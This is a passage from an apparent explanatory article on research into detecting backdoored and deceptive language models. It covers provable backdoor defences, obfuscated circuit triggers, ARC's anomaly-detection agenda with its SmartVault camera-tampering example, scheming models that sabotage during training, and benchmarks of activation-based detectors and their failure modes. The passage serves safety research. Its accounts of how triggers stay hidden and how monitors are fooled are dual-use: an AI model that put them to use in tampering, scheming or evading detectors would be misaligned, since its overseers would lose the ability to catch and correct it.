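Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender will tolerate a 1% chance of losing. The defender rejects any input whose path checks 17 or more different bits. A random input reaches a given leaf at the end of such a path with probability at most 2⁻¹⁷, or one in 131,072. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so the defender rejects a clean input less than 1% of the time.

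This catches the trigger because the original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that takes the same path as *x*\* in both. If that path checks *k* bits in the original tree and *k*\* in the backdoored one, these inputs make up at least 2^−(*k*+*k*\*) of the total, and the rules cap that share at ε. For ε below one in 10 billion, *k* + *k*\* must be at least 34. For more than 99% of triggers, the original tree's path checks at most 16 bits, so the backdoored tree's path must check at least 18, and the defender rejects.

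The defence takes about as long as running the tree once. Any learner would need many examples, so if obtaining each one takes about as long as running the tree, defence is faster than learning. This is a weaker result than showing that trees are impossible to learn. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for learning trees from random examples, but one exists for learners who can choose their own inputs, as a defender who has the tree can.

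For oversight, how the defence works matters more than its speed. It checks how the tree reached its answer and rejects answers reached by a rare route. It does this without comparing the answer with a prediction or running the tree on another input. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic*.

### Circuits that hide their triggers

Boolean circuits, which are built from logic gates, are essentially as expressive as neural networks. For circuits of polynomial size, the result on detecting backdoors is negative if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

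One assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The other is that *indistinguishability obfuscation* exists, an efficient way of rewriting circuits without changing what they do. If two circuits behave identically, nobody limited to polynomial time can tell which of them a rewritten version came from. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

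Given both assumptions, Christiano and colleagues proved that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable. The attacker can plant a backdoor that changes the output only on the trigger, and every polynomial-time defender does only negligibly better than guessing, even though the defender can see the whole circuit and the trigger.

A defender with unlimited time would win the same game almost every time. A class of circuits that each take a million bits to describe has a VC dimension of at most a million. If inputs are 100 bits long and the backdoor changes a single answer, ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the defender's chance of losing is below one in 10²². So the circuit contains the information needed to catch the trigger, but a defender with limited time cannot extract it.

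The boundary between possible and impossible defence lies somewhere between decision trees and general circuits. Christiano and colleagues asked whether circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs are efficiently defendable. This question is open, although such circuits are not efficiently learnable under another cryptographic assumption.

### Which claims about discriminators survive

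The circuit theorem does not refute the claim that an efficient discriminator always exists. If a backdoor has one trigger, *x*\*, the program "reject if the input is *x*\*" is a perfect discriminator and is only slightly longer than *x*\*. Learning this discriminator from labels is just as trivial, because the labelled trigger is the only abnormal example there is.

Under the two assumptions, no efficient procedure can find a working discriminator for every circuit when given the circuit and its normal examples. If one existed, the defender in the game could run it and win, which the assumptions rule out. The defender has the model and a supply of almost entirely normal examples, which is very nearly what an overseer has in mechanistic anomaly detection.

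A general conjecture might still hold if scrambled code no longer contains two mechanisms, but that would not help the defender, who still has to decide whether to trust the answer.

The theorem also weakens the Alignment Research Center's hope that a discriminator shorter than the model will be no harder to find than the model was. Here the discriminator is far shorter than the circuit. The attacker knew the trigger while building the circuit, but nobody who has only the finished circuit can find the discriminator efficiently.

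### Watching the network form

ARC plans to monitor how a network is built by recording structure as training adds it to the weights. In 2026, ARC's Mike Winer described such monitoring as necessary for probes that hold up against an adversary.

The circuit theorem offers some support for this idea. The attacker in the proof uses a secret key, and Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. A record of training might play the same role for a neural network.

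ARC had earlier sketched how this could work for local search, which tries small random changes to a model and keeps those that improve it. Suppose the overseer has a good explanation of the model at step *N*. If the explanation needs to change no more than the model did to remain good at step *N* + 1, then finding that change should be no harder than the training step was. The overseer would never have to decode the finished network from scratch. ARC thought it very plausible that an argument for local search would extend to gradient descent, but it had not proved that the changes to the explanation would stay that small.

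In Winer's version, the overseer keeps a body of advice for estimating how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. When a Go-playing model learns that a certain kind of position calls for a certain kind of move, that rule goes into the advice as well. A scientific fact that the model had learned and people had not would also go in, so a harmful plan that relied on the fact would raise the estimate. Winer accepted that this loosely resembles training a second model that people know to be honest.

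But a key is short and the proof specifies exactly how to use it, whereas a training record is an enormous list of changes to unlabelled numbers. The overseer would have to recognise the structure in them. Winer acknowledged that ARC has no complete account of how to encode structure or use it, and does not fully understand even one non-trivial case. He thought continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano put the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI overtakes its work at about 10%. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently.

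The approach also requires access to the training run. Someone who downloads a finished network has only the weights, so they are in the defender's position in the game.

### Trained networks and deliberate scrambling

ARC studied backdoors partly as a model of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. In this analogy, *f* is a model that always cooperates, *f*\* is a deceptive model, and the trigger is an input suggesting that training is over. Ordinary training corresponds to the attacker, since nobody inserts the backdoor deliberately.

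Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as cryptographic obfuscation, so the negative theorem does not show that triggers in trained networks are undetectable. But ARC considers it much more plausible that training could hide a mechanism in a looser sense, since researchers still cannot interpret most of what happens in trained networks. No theorem establishes how hard it is to uncover a mechanism that training has accidentally hidden in this way.

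The positive results do not transfer easily to deceptive models either. ARC thinks it reasonable to assume that ε is small enough for the voting defence, because training would expose more frequent differences between a deceptive model and a cooperative one, and gradient descent would remove them. But the defence also assumes a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to defect by reasoning about its situation. The defender's newly trained copies might learn to reason the same way, since they come from a training process similar to the one that produced the original.

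Christiano and colleagues proved almost the same guarantee for a defence that does not retrain from scratch. It picks a random function close to the suspicious one and checks whether the two agree on the input. They hope that approximations that need little compute could work on real models, and perhaps even find anomalies that were in *f* from the start. The defence still relies on deceptive behaviour being unusual among similar functions. ARC worries that many such methods would favour deception, because pursuing a goal by reasoning about consequences may be a simpler and more general strategy than the alternatives.

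A mechanistic defence might avoid this problem by identifying the computation a model uses to distinguish being in training from being out of it, then flagging inputs on which that computation is unusual, regardless of how the trigger arose. But the decision-tree defence works because each input follows one visible path, and neural networks have no such path to measure.

A backdoor can evade detection even in a small logical formula. Thomas Read found one that defeats a natural defence, which is to record which combinations of values reach each gate on random inputs, then flag any input that produces a rare combination. The original function outputs 1 when the last two of its *n* bits are both 1. The backdoored formula differs from it on a single input, in which every bit is 1 except the last. With 30 bits, that is one input in about a billion, but every gate receives every combination of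 values on at least an eighth of all inputs.

Multiplying out the brackets gives an equivalent formula in which the backdoor is obvious. One part checks whether the first 29 bits are all 1, which happens for about one random input in 500 million. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence could start by rewriting the formula, but they do not give a general method for finding a version that exposes the trigger.

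## Using an explanation of normal behaviour to detect abnormal causes

Unlike a decision tree, a neural network has no visible path to check, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use an explanation of the network's normal behaviour instead. Christiano described this approach for ARC in 2022. An algorithm first finds an explanation for why the SmartVault's predictor so often forecasts a safe diamond on the trusted set. When the predictor also forecasts a safe diamond for a new plan, the algorithm checks whether the same explanation covers that forecast.

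### What the explanation has to cover

A forecast of a safe diamond is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to take the right values, the views from different cameras have to match, and the object has to keep its shape and position from frame to frame. ARC wants to explain this pattern in terms of the weights and the inputs alone, since these determine the forecast however training arrived at the weights. An explanation based on training would be that it rewarded the predictor for matching real footage, and real diamonds stay where they are. That doesn't help the overseer, because training also rewards the predictor for correctly forecasting what a hacked camera will show.

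If the normal explanation is that the diamond's atoms keep their arrangement, it should also say that they do so because small disturbances cannot dislodge them. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for an atom-for-atom replica. The arrangement is the same afterwards, but only because someone engineered a huge disturbance to leave no trace. An explanation that relies on disturbances being small does not cover this case, so the algorithm should flag it.

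ARC is looking for an argument that a large predictor's weights keep objects in place, like those mathematicians give for why an unproved statement is probably true. Such an argument is weaker than a proof, which ARC does not expect anyone to produce.

### Estimates that presume independence

A heuristic argument is a way to estimate a quantity from what you know so far and revise the estimate when someone points out something new. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies arguments that treat quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

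Suppose the vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and each gives a normal reading in 90% of the predictor's forecasts. If we presume the readings are independent, we estimate that both are normal in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of forecasts. If both are actually normal in 90%, the estimate is too low by 0.09. This difference is the covariance of the two readings, and it needs an explanation. The explanation might be that the diamond is on the plate in 90% of the forecasts, and that each reading is normal exactly when the diamond is there. Adding this argument raises the estimate to 90%. The argument is still not a proof, and a further argument could change the estimate again.

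Mathematicians have long reasoned like this, but nobody has a formal language for it comparable to the one for proofs. Christiano and colleagues left open whether any procedure could accept the arguments that seem valid without also accepting spurious ones. The anomaly detector needs such a procedure because its explanations may be as large as the network, and no person will read them.

### Gliders and the cost of finding an explanation

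Even with a formal language, the plan would be impractical if explaining a network took far longer than training it. The Alignment Research Center's main reason for hope comes from an example in the Game of Life, which uses a 100 × 100 grid with sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75). In the trusted examples, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes 200 steps to cross the 50 cells between the sensors. In an abnormal case, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

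An algorithm that separates these cases has to discover gliders, which do not appear in the rules of the game. ARC expects a search to find them about as quickly as the simulation produces them. Suppose one in 10,000 random patches of cells produces a glider, and the model simulates a million patches. About 100 gliders will emerge, and a search that tries a million random patches should find about as many.

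If a pattern emerges from only one patch in a billion, the same search will almost certainly miss it. But the pattern will appear in only about one run of the model in a thousand, so it can account for very little of the normal correlation between the sensors, and the explanation can leave it out. If someone later builds an input around that pattern, the detector should flag the input because the explanation doesn't cover the pattern.

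ARC hopes that something similar holds for trained networks, so that finding an explanation never takes much more computation than finding and running the model. But the important structure in a trained network comes from training as well as from chance, which is partly why ARC wants to build the explanation during training. ARC had neither a proof of this bound on computation nor a clear counterexample.

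### Facts that the network cannot explain

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who imagined the defence by nanobots, thinks the plan is most likely to fail at the search for explanations. He argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that some of what a network does has no explanation inside it. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history, so the search has to treat this as a brute fact. But if the search can also treat "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to" as a brute fact, it will leave unexplained the behaviour the overseer wanted it to examine.

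It is not obvious how deep an explanation should go. A model might use the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having any theory that connects them. A search rewarded for deeper explanations could use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never learned, before it found anything related to deception.

Explanations in terms of goals cause a similar problem. People expect food in the shops because competent staff have the job of stocking the shelves, and it is hard to explain a world full of people concisely without mentioning their goals and competence. But "a competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond" explains the footage equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

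ARC usually answered that the explanation needs to contain only as much information as the model does, but Matolcsi did not see how to make this precise. An ARC researcher who replied to him came to agree that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem. In a 2026 comment under the post, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that the group now has "much clearer answers" to most of Matolcsi's questions.

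### Which reasons the overseer can rely on

Suppose the search succeeds and finds several reasons why the diamond looks safe. One of them may be tampering, because even a carefully prepared trusted set can contain a little of it, and nothing in the explanation labels it as bad. Under ARC's cautious rule, ε is the allowance for bad reasons, and a permitted set of reasons is one that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect. A new case gets the lowest score that any permitted set gives it:

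score(*x*) = min over permitted sets *S* of the share of the effect on *x* that *S* explains.

If three reasons have weights 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and ε is 0.02, a permitted set must have a total weight of at least 0.98.

| Weight of the reason | Weight left without it | Can the overseer drop it? | A new case due entirely to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | No | Scores 1 and passes |
| 0.39 | 0.61 | No | Scores 1 and passes |
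| 0.01 | 0.99 | Yes | Scores 0 and gets flagged |

A case that depends 70% on the most common reason and 30% on the rarest one scores 0.7, so the overseer also has to decide what score is too low.

Now suppose the search returns a finer explanation, which divides the reason with weight 0.39 into 39 reasons of 0.01 each. They might be 39 slightly different ways in which the predictor keeps track of solid objects. The predictor and its forecasts have not changed, but the overseer can now drop any one of the 39 and still keep 0.99 of the effect, so the rule flags every case due to one of them. It now flags 40% of ordinary cases instead of 1%, and if only the original rare reason was tampering, 39 out of every 40 alarms are false.

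If the overseer lowered ε to 0.005, no reason of weight 0.01 could be dropped. The false alarms would stop, but the detector would also miss the tampering. The rule avoids both errors only if the trusted set contains so little tampering that ε can be larger than the tampering's share and smaller than the weight of every legitimate reason. ARC also suggests having the AI propose plans whose reasons occur in roughly the usual proportions. The overseer could then score the plans as a group, and every permitted set would explain at least about 98% of the group.

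The Alignment Research Center considered these false alarms mild and manageable. Whether that is right depends on how finely real explanations divide into parts, which nobody knows yet.

### When a good defence is also abnormal

Benign novelty is harder to deal with. If the trusted set contains no robberies, a clever defence against a thief is as new to the detector as tampering. Neither has any weight in the explanation, so changing ε does not help.

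Christiano thought the method could still be useful, because an AI could carry out plans that no person understands as long as the diamond stayed visible for the usual reason. If the aim is to catch a deceptive model, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to examine more closely. But the vault's owner needs the AI to defend the diamond in situations outside the trusted set. People may be unable to judge those defences, so the detector has to separate harmless novelty from harmful novelty.

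### Two sensors with a common cause

Christiano's fix uses the camera and the pressure plate together. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if a defence stops the thief, both readings are normal because the diamond is there. If the thief tampers with both sensors, each reading is normal because of a separate act of tampering. So the algorithm should look for an explanation of why the two readings agree, instead of why the diamond looks safe.

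As before, the algorithm looks for the permitted set of reasons that explains the new case worst. But the set now also has to explain each reading in the new case separately. This extra condition treats a new defence and tampering differently:

- **A new defence.** To explain the separate readings, the set must include the link from the defence to the diamond being safe. It must also include the link from the diamond being safe to the agreement between the sensors, because this link accounts for the 0.09 on the trusted set. The two links together explain why the readings agree in the new case, so there is no alarm.
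- **Tampering.** The set can include the effect of the tampering on each reading but leave out its effect on their agreement, since the trusted set can be explained without it. The agreement in the new case is then unexplained, and the alarm goes off.

The thief's decision to tamper is also a common cause of both readings, but it is not the common cause that explains the trusted set.

A convincing fake of the right weight could still go undetected, because both sensors would be responding to the same object on the plate. Christiano replies that the real world has a far richer set of relationships than two sensors provide, and these might be enough to identify the diamond itself. He thought this fix looked plausible for the simple explanations ARC was then studying, but set it aside until the group knew more about how its explanations would work.

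### The incoherence of half-finished tampering

ARC's later proposal, as Matolcsi describes it, relies on tampering being fragile. Suppose a plan corrupts two cameras. If the AI carried out only half of it, one camera would show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Half of an honest plan might leave the door unlocked and let the thief take the diamond, but then both cameras would show the empty pedestal. The overseer could therefore delete parts of a plan, use the predictor to generate the footage for each shortened version, and reject the plan if any version led to inconsistent footage.

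Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and might sometimes be useful, but he doubts that it can rescue ARC's plan. Nobody has worked out how to do it, and he does not see why it needs heuristic arguments. An overseer could delete actions at random, or add noise to the AI's activations, without any explanation of the model. The number of possible deletions also grows exponentially, so a sequence of 30 actions has more than a billion shortened versions, though he expects that an efficient search could get around this.

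Tampering by proxy is a more serious problem. If the AI plans to hire people to corrupt the cameras, deleting half of its plan might leave only an offer of work that nobody accepts. The cameras would then accurately show whatever happens in the vault, and the footage would be consistent. ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, such as the step in which the hired people corrupt one of the cameras. But an honest plan also depends on many background facts, such as gravity being constant, and Matolcsi had no idea whether deleting one of those would make the forecast incoherent.

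The test can also flag honest plans. Suppose a thief tries to corrupt both cameras and the AI protects both. Half of the AI's plan would protect only one, the thief would corrupt the other, and the footage would be inconsistent. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

### A schemer's usual reason

ARC also hoped that anomaly detection would catch a *schemer*, a deceptively aligned model that seeks power. Such a model might not need to deceive the cameras if it could do irreversible harm before anyone reacted. Matolcsi objects that a schemer may betray its users for the same reason it behaved well in training, which is that it does whatever is most useful for gaining power.

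Christiano's reply to Varma, that an explanation could treat the decision to tell the truth as fixed, might also apply here. Matolcsi accepts that some way of drawing the line might catch the betrayal without too many false alarms, but he never understood why ARC believes that one must exist. He adds that a schemer may already have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage in training. The trusted set would then contain examples of betrayal, and an accurate explanation of that set would include the motive. A more varied trusted set would reduce false alarms about new situations but make it harder to be sure that the set contains no sabotage.

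ARC often works on an easier version of the problem in which anomalies are clearly defined. People have a trusted model *T* that is safe but very slow, because it reasons at length before it answers. They train a faster model *U* to give the same answers. An anomaly is any input on which *U* gives a different answer from *T*, and the detector has to flag these inputs in about the time it takes to run *U*, without running *T*.

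Matolcsi thinks that having *T* helps little. *T* defines what an anomaly is, but the detector still has to find something in *U* that reveals what *T* would have answered. Suppose *T* plays chess by examining every possible continuation, which takes exponential time, and *U* is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but he cannot imagine matching *U*'s activations to the steps of that exhaustive search. If *T* reasons in text, looks things up online or consults people, he expects matching them to be even harder. ARC thinks it must solve this version to solve the general problem, so if he is right, the general problem is out of reach too.

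### From single cases to averages

By 2026 anomaly detection was "mostly on the back burner" at ARC, according to Winer. He marked it as the only optional one of the plan's five ingredients and wrote that he could not begin to spell out how it would work. Christiano still has this aim, writing in *Returning to ARC* that he would focus for the next six months on finding mechanistic explanations and then using them to detect and address misalignment.

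ARC has made more progress on what explanations are and what they can achieve. Its computational no-coincidence conjecture says that if a reversible circuit has a certain very unlikely property, that no input ending in *n* zeros leads to an output ending in *n* zeros, then a short explanation of this exists that a computer can check. A single structural fact can completely change the estimated probability of the property. Suppose the circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and shuffles only the other 2*n*. There are then only 2*ⁿ* separate chances for the property to fail instead of 2²*ⁿ*, each with probability 2⁻*ⁿ*, and the estimate becomes

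(1 − 2⁻*ⁿ*)^(2*ⁿ*) ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 37%.

For 99% of random circuits, the checker must also reject every explanation offered. ARC notes that raising the 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, an open question about whether claims that no solution exists always have short proofs. The 99% version lets the checker accept some circuits that lack the property. If the conjecture proved false, ARC might lose confidence that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

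Matolcsi finds the general idea dubious even within mathematics, citing Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect that one exists for every size divisible by four, but ARC could not find a simple heuristic argument for this conjecture. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

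### The matching sampling principle

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a standard that researchers can test on particular kinds of network. Suppose someone wants to know a network's average output. They could run it on 1/ε² random inputs and take the mean, which has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The matching sampling principle holds that for every architecture there is an estimator *G* that does at least as well in about the same time, using the weights θ and an explanation π that is not much longer than θ:

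(*G*(θ, π, ε) − E[*M*_θ(*x*)])² ≤ ε² · Var[*M*_θ(*x*)].

As it stands, π could be a trivial explanation that just contains the average. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts, fixes one at random, and asks for the average over the other. The bound has to hold on average over the random choices of the fixed part, and π is too short to list the answer for every choice.

The estimator also has to be *mechanistic*, which ARC illustrates with a network that takes 20-bit inputs. Suppose a simple heuristic argument suggests that the network's average output is 0, but the estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it can't assume that the other million or so inputs behave like those 100 without a structural explanation of why the output is always 1. This makes sense for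 a model that may behave well on every input anyone has tried but badly on others, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

Explanations could be most valuable for rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. If each holds on one input in a million, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, whereas about three million are enough to estimate the three chances separately. But if the explanation were wrong about independence and two of the conditions always occurred together, the true chance would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher.

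The principle does not guarantee that anyone can find π. A stronger version, which ARC calls "train and explain", requires an algorithm that follows the training run and produces π in time proportional to the training time. An overseer needs this stronger version, and ARC thinks doubling the cost of training would be well worth it to avoid catastrophe. But both versions concern averages. An accurate estimate of how often a model tampers would not identify the plan that tampers, although ARC believes mechanistic estimates can help with that too.

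### From random networks to trained ones

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, more efficiently than sampling does. An MLP repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to each result. The networks had random weights, and the average was over random inputs from a bell-shaped distribution.

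*Cumulant propagation* describes the activations at each layer with summary numbers called cumulants, and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without running any inputs through the network. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. The method tracks cumulants up to some order *K* and mostly ignores the rest. In a random network of width *n*, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*nᴷ*.

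Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm takes time of order *n*/ε² to reach the accuracy that sampling reaches in order *n*²/ε². The proof assumes that the function applied at each layer is a polynomial and that the required error is small enough. In experiments at width 256 with a more common function, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling, though the theory predicts that it would outperform sampling in a wider network.

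It also estimated the probabilities of rare events, around one in 570,000, with a relative error below 30%. This took about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, which would usually have included no examples of such events.

The proof averages over random weights, so it does not cover trained networks. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 network. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights. They suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, and think identifying the structured part will probably require a record of the training.

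The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) most direct attempt to analyse a trained network uses one with a single, extremely wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the weights after that layer. Cumulant propagation is not expected to work even for this network, because the trained weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest. In 2025 ARC believed it could collect the information it needed during training, but the resulting estimate was an infinite sum that it could not yet approximate efficiently in every case.

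Real inputs are also difficult because nobody has a formula for the footage a vault will record or the questions people will ask a chatbot. Winer thinks it is safe to learn about these inputs by sampling because nature, unlike the model, has not been optimised by gradient descent to look good to people. ARC had spent very little time on this problem by 2026, but Winer thought it had become a series of well-defined technical questions.

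## Experiments with detectors that see only normal behaviour

ARC cannot yet explain a trained network well enough to build the detector it wants, but researchers have tested cruder ones. They train a second mechanism into a model, show a detector only cases where the normal mechanism was at work, and check whether it flags cases where the second one was. These experiments test the discovery claim, because the detector gets no labelled examples of the abnormal mechanism. Erik Jenner and his collaborators see such work as a complement to ARC's theory. They want to build progressively harder benchmarks, and better detectors to go with them, without first defining a model's "reasons".

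### Distance from normal activations

The basic method measures how far the activations on a new input lie from those on the trusted set. It takes one layer of the network, records the layer's activations *h* on every trusted example, and computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which lists how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together. The score of a new input is its *Mahalanobis distance*:

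*d* = √[(*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)].

Because of Σ⁻¹, a departure from the mean counts for more in directions where the trusted activations hardly vary.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons. On the trusted set each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. For activations (*x*, *y*) the formula becomes

*d*² = (*x*² − 1.8*xy* + *y*²) ÷ 0.19.

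An input that produces (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1, and one that produces (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5. The second input counts as more suspicious because one neuron went up while the other went down, which almost never happens on the trusted set. This is so even though (1, −1) is nearer to the mean in straight-line distance and neither of its values is unusual alone.

The detector needs only one run of the network per input and no explanation of what the neurons do. But green walls might still raise the score, and the detector would miss a tampering plan whose activations combined in familiar ways.

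### Alice, Bob and a shortcut

In 2023 the AI research group EleutherAI created a test in which one model has two ways of answering. The researchers fine-tuned language models, which means they trained existing models further on a narrower task. The models learned to answer as accurately as they could when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". Bob's rule is sometimes right, so the two characters can give the same answer but reach it differently.

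EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that a simple detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.95 on this test, and nearly 0.99 on the datasets where the models had learned the strongest difference between the characters. But the trusted set contained only prompts with the name Alice, so every abnormal prompt included a name absent from that set. A detector could get a perfect score by responding to the unfamiliar name, without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer.

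Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts use four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts use the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. Every test name is therefore new to the detector, whether it is Alice-like or Bob-like. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection much worse on many datasets and better on only one.

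The experiments may still leave the detector a shortcut. The model has to learn during fine-tuning which names belong to which group, because the group determines how it should answer, and a detector could react to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name. That would still reveal which mechanism was about to run, but it would give little evidence of whether the detector can recognise faulty reasoning without such a label.

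### From easy questions to hard ones

Johnston and colleagues used twelve sets of questions, on subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. They drew the trusted set from the easiest quarter of each and the test set from the hardest quarter. A detector therefore has to accept normal answers to questions harder than any it has seen. An overseer who has checked a system on simple tasks faces the same problem when judging it on difficult ones.

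The experiments tested many detectors on Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors used activations directly. Others estimated how much replacing an attention head's output with its average would change the model's yes-or-no answer. Attention heads are components that move information between words. The detectors turned the activations or estimated changes into a score using Mahalanobis distance or the *local outlier factor*, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are.

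Their best detector also received the test cases, without labels. It rescales the test activations by the trusted covariance and looks for the direction in which they vary most beyond what is normal. It then scores each case by a blend of its Mahalanobis distance and its distance along that direction. These are average AUROCs across the datasets:

| Detector | Unlabelled test cases? | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
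|---|---|---|---|
| Blend of Mahalanobis distance and the test data's most unusual direction | Yes | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | No | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | No | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor on the estimated effects of attention heads | No | 0.850 | 0.730 |

Some of the other ideas failed. One detector measured how far the Mistral model's answer moved when the question was repeated after the statement "one answer is no". It averaged 0.506, no better than guessing. A probe trained to separate common misconceptions from true statements reached only 0.642, so whatever marks Bob's answers inside the model doesn't much resemble a general sign of falsehood.

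On Mistral, the best detector scored 0.964 on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, and still scored 0.926 when Johnston and colleagues counted only questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer. The second score is the most encouraging result for oversight because it means the detector could usually tell apart two mechanisms that produce the same output, with no labelled examples of one of them.

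But access to test cases is a large advantage. Bob has a single odd strategy and appears often in the test, so his cases all deviate in the same direction, which the detector can find. Johnston and colleagues compare this to an overseer who collects suspicious behaviour as it occurs and gradually gets better at catching it. An overseer who has to catch the abnormal mechanism the first time it appears has only the trusted set, so the scores in the lower rows apply. The SmartVault's owner is in that position if even one successful theft is too many.

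### Where the detectors failed

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On arithmetic, several detectors separated Alice from Bob perfectly or nearly so. On questions about city populations, no detector that combined its scores across Llama's layers got above 0.581, even though Llama had learned to treat the two characters differently on that task.

Sometimes one detector worked well, but nobody could have known in advance which one would. One task is to judge whether one statement follows from another. On Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.513 on this task when applied to activations and 0.957 when applied to the estimated effects of attention heads, yet activations gave better results on most other tasks. Johnston and colleagues had labels to compare the detectors with, but an overseer would have to choose one without them. Using several detectors together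 might not help either. Methods based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs, and simply combining activations with estimated effects did not improve the results.

Detectors can perform poorly when normal behaviour itself looks unfamiliar, as the dataset of science questions shows. By accident, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even an honest answer to a hard question departed from the trusted set. The best score from a detector without test data was 0.642 on Mistral. Johnston and colleagues kept the dataset to test the detectors on an extreme shift, though they had not intended one so large.

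The best predictor of a detector's success was the distance between the model's activations for Alice and for Bob. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* measures this as the squared distance between the two average activations, divided by the total variance. The two characters' activations were closer together in Llama than in Mistral, although Llama was usually better at the tasks. This is partly because Llama had learned Bob's habits less strongly, and on a few datasets barely at all. But Llama was still clearly following his rule on some tasks where the detectors did badly. Two models are too few to show that detection gets harder as models improve. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and it gave the work a lower priority.

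EleutherAI had also hoped that methods that estimate the effects of internal components would beat those that only compare activations, since effects are closer to what "mechanism" means. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the new methods did so consistently. However, results on the dataset about statements that follow from each other suggest that estimating effects can reveal things that comparing activations misses.

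### Whether two answers depend on the same weights

All detectors that read activations can fail when someone has trained the model so that its internal representations look normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make small random changes to the network's weights and measure how its loss changes on different inputs, without using activations. If the network classifies two images using the part that detects aeroplane wings, damage to that part should raise the loss on both. If it classifies one of them as an aeroplane because of a hidden trigger, the loss on that image should rise and fall in response to different weight changes.

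For a new input *x*, nobody may know the correct answer, so the method uses the answer *ŷ* that the unchanged model gave. The score is

score(*x*) = average over trusted cases *z* of Cov_*w*[ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)],

where *w* is a randomly changed copy of the weights, ℓ is the loss, and Cov_*w* is the covariance across many such copies. A low score means that the trusted cases do not account for the answer. The random changes stay close to the trained weights and favour copies that still do well on trusted data. In practice Keenan and colleagues mostly replace covariance with correlation, because abnormal cases tend to have losses that swing widely and would otherwise dominate. For image classifiers they sometimes average within each class and keep the highest result, since a normal picture of a frog only has to resemble other frogs.

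Suppose three changed copies of the weights give a trusted case losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. A new case with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a correlation of 1 with it, because each loss is twice as large. A new case with losses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 has a correlation of 0, so this trusted case doesn't help explain it. The real method repeats the comparison with hundreds or thousands of trusted cases and up to 2,000 copies of the weights.

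### Results on planted backdoors

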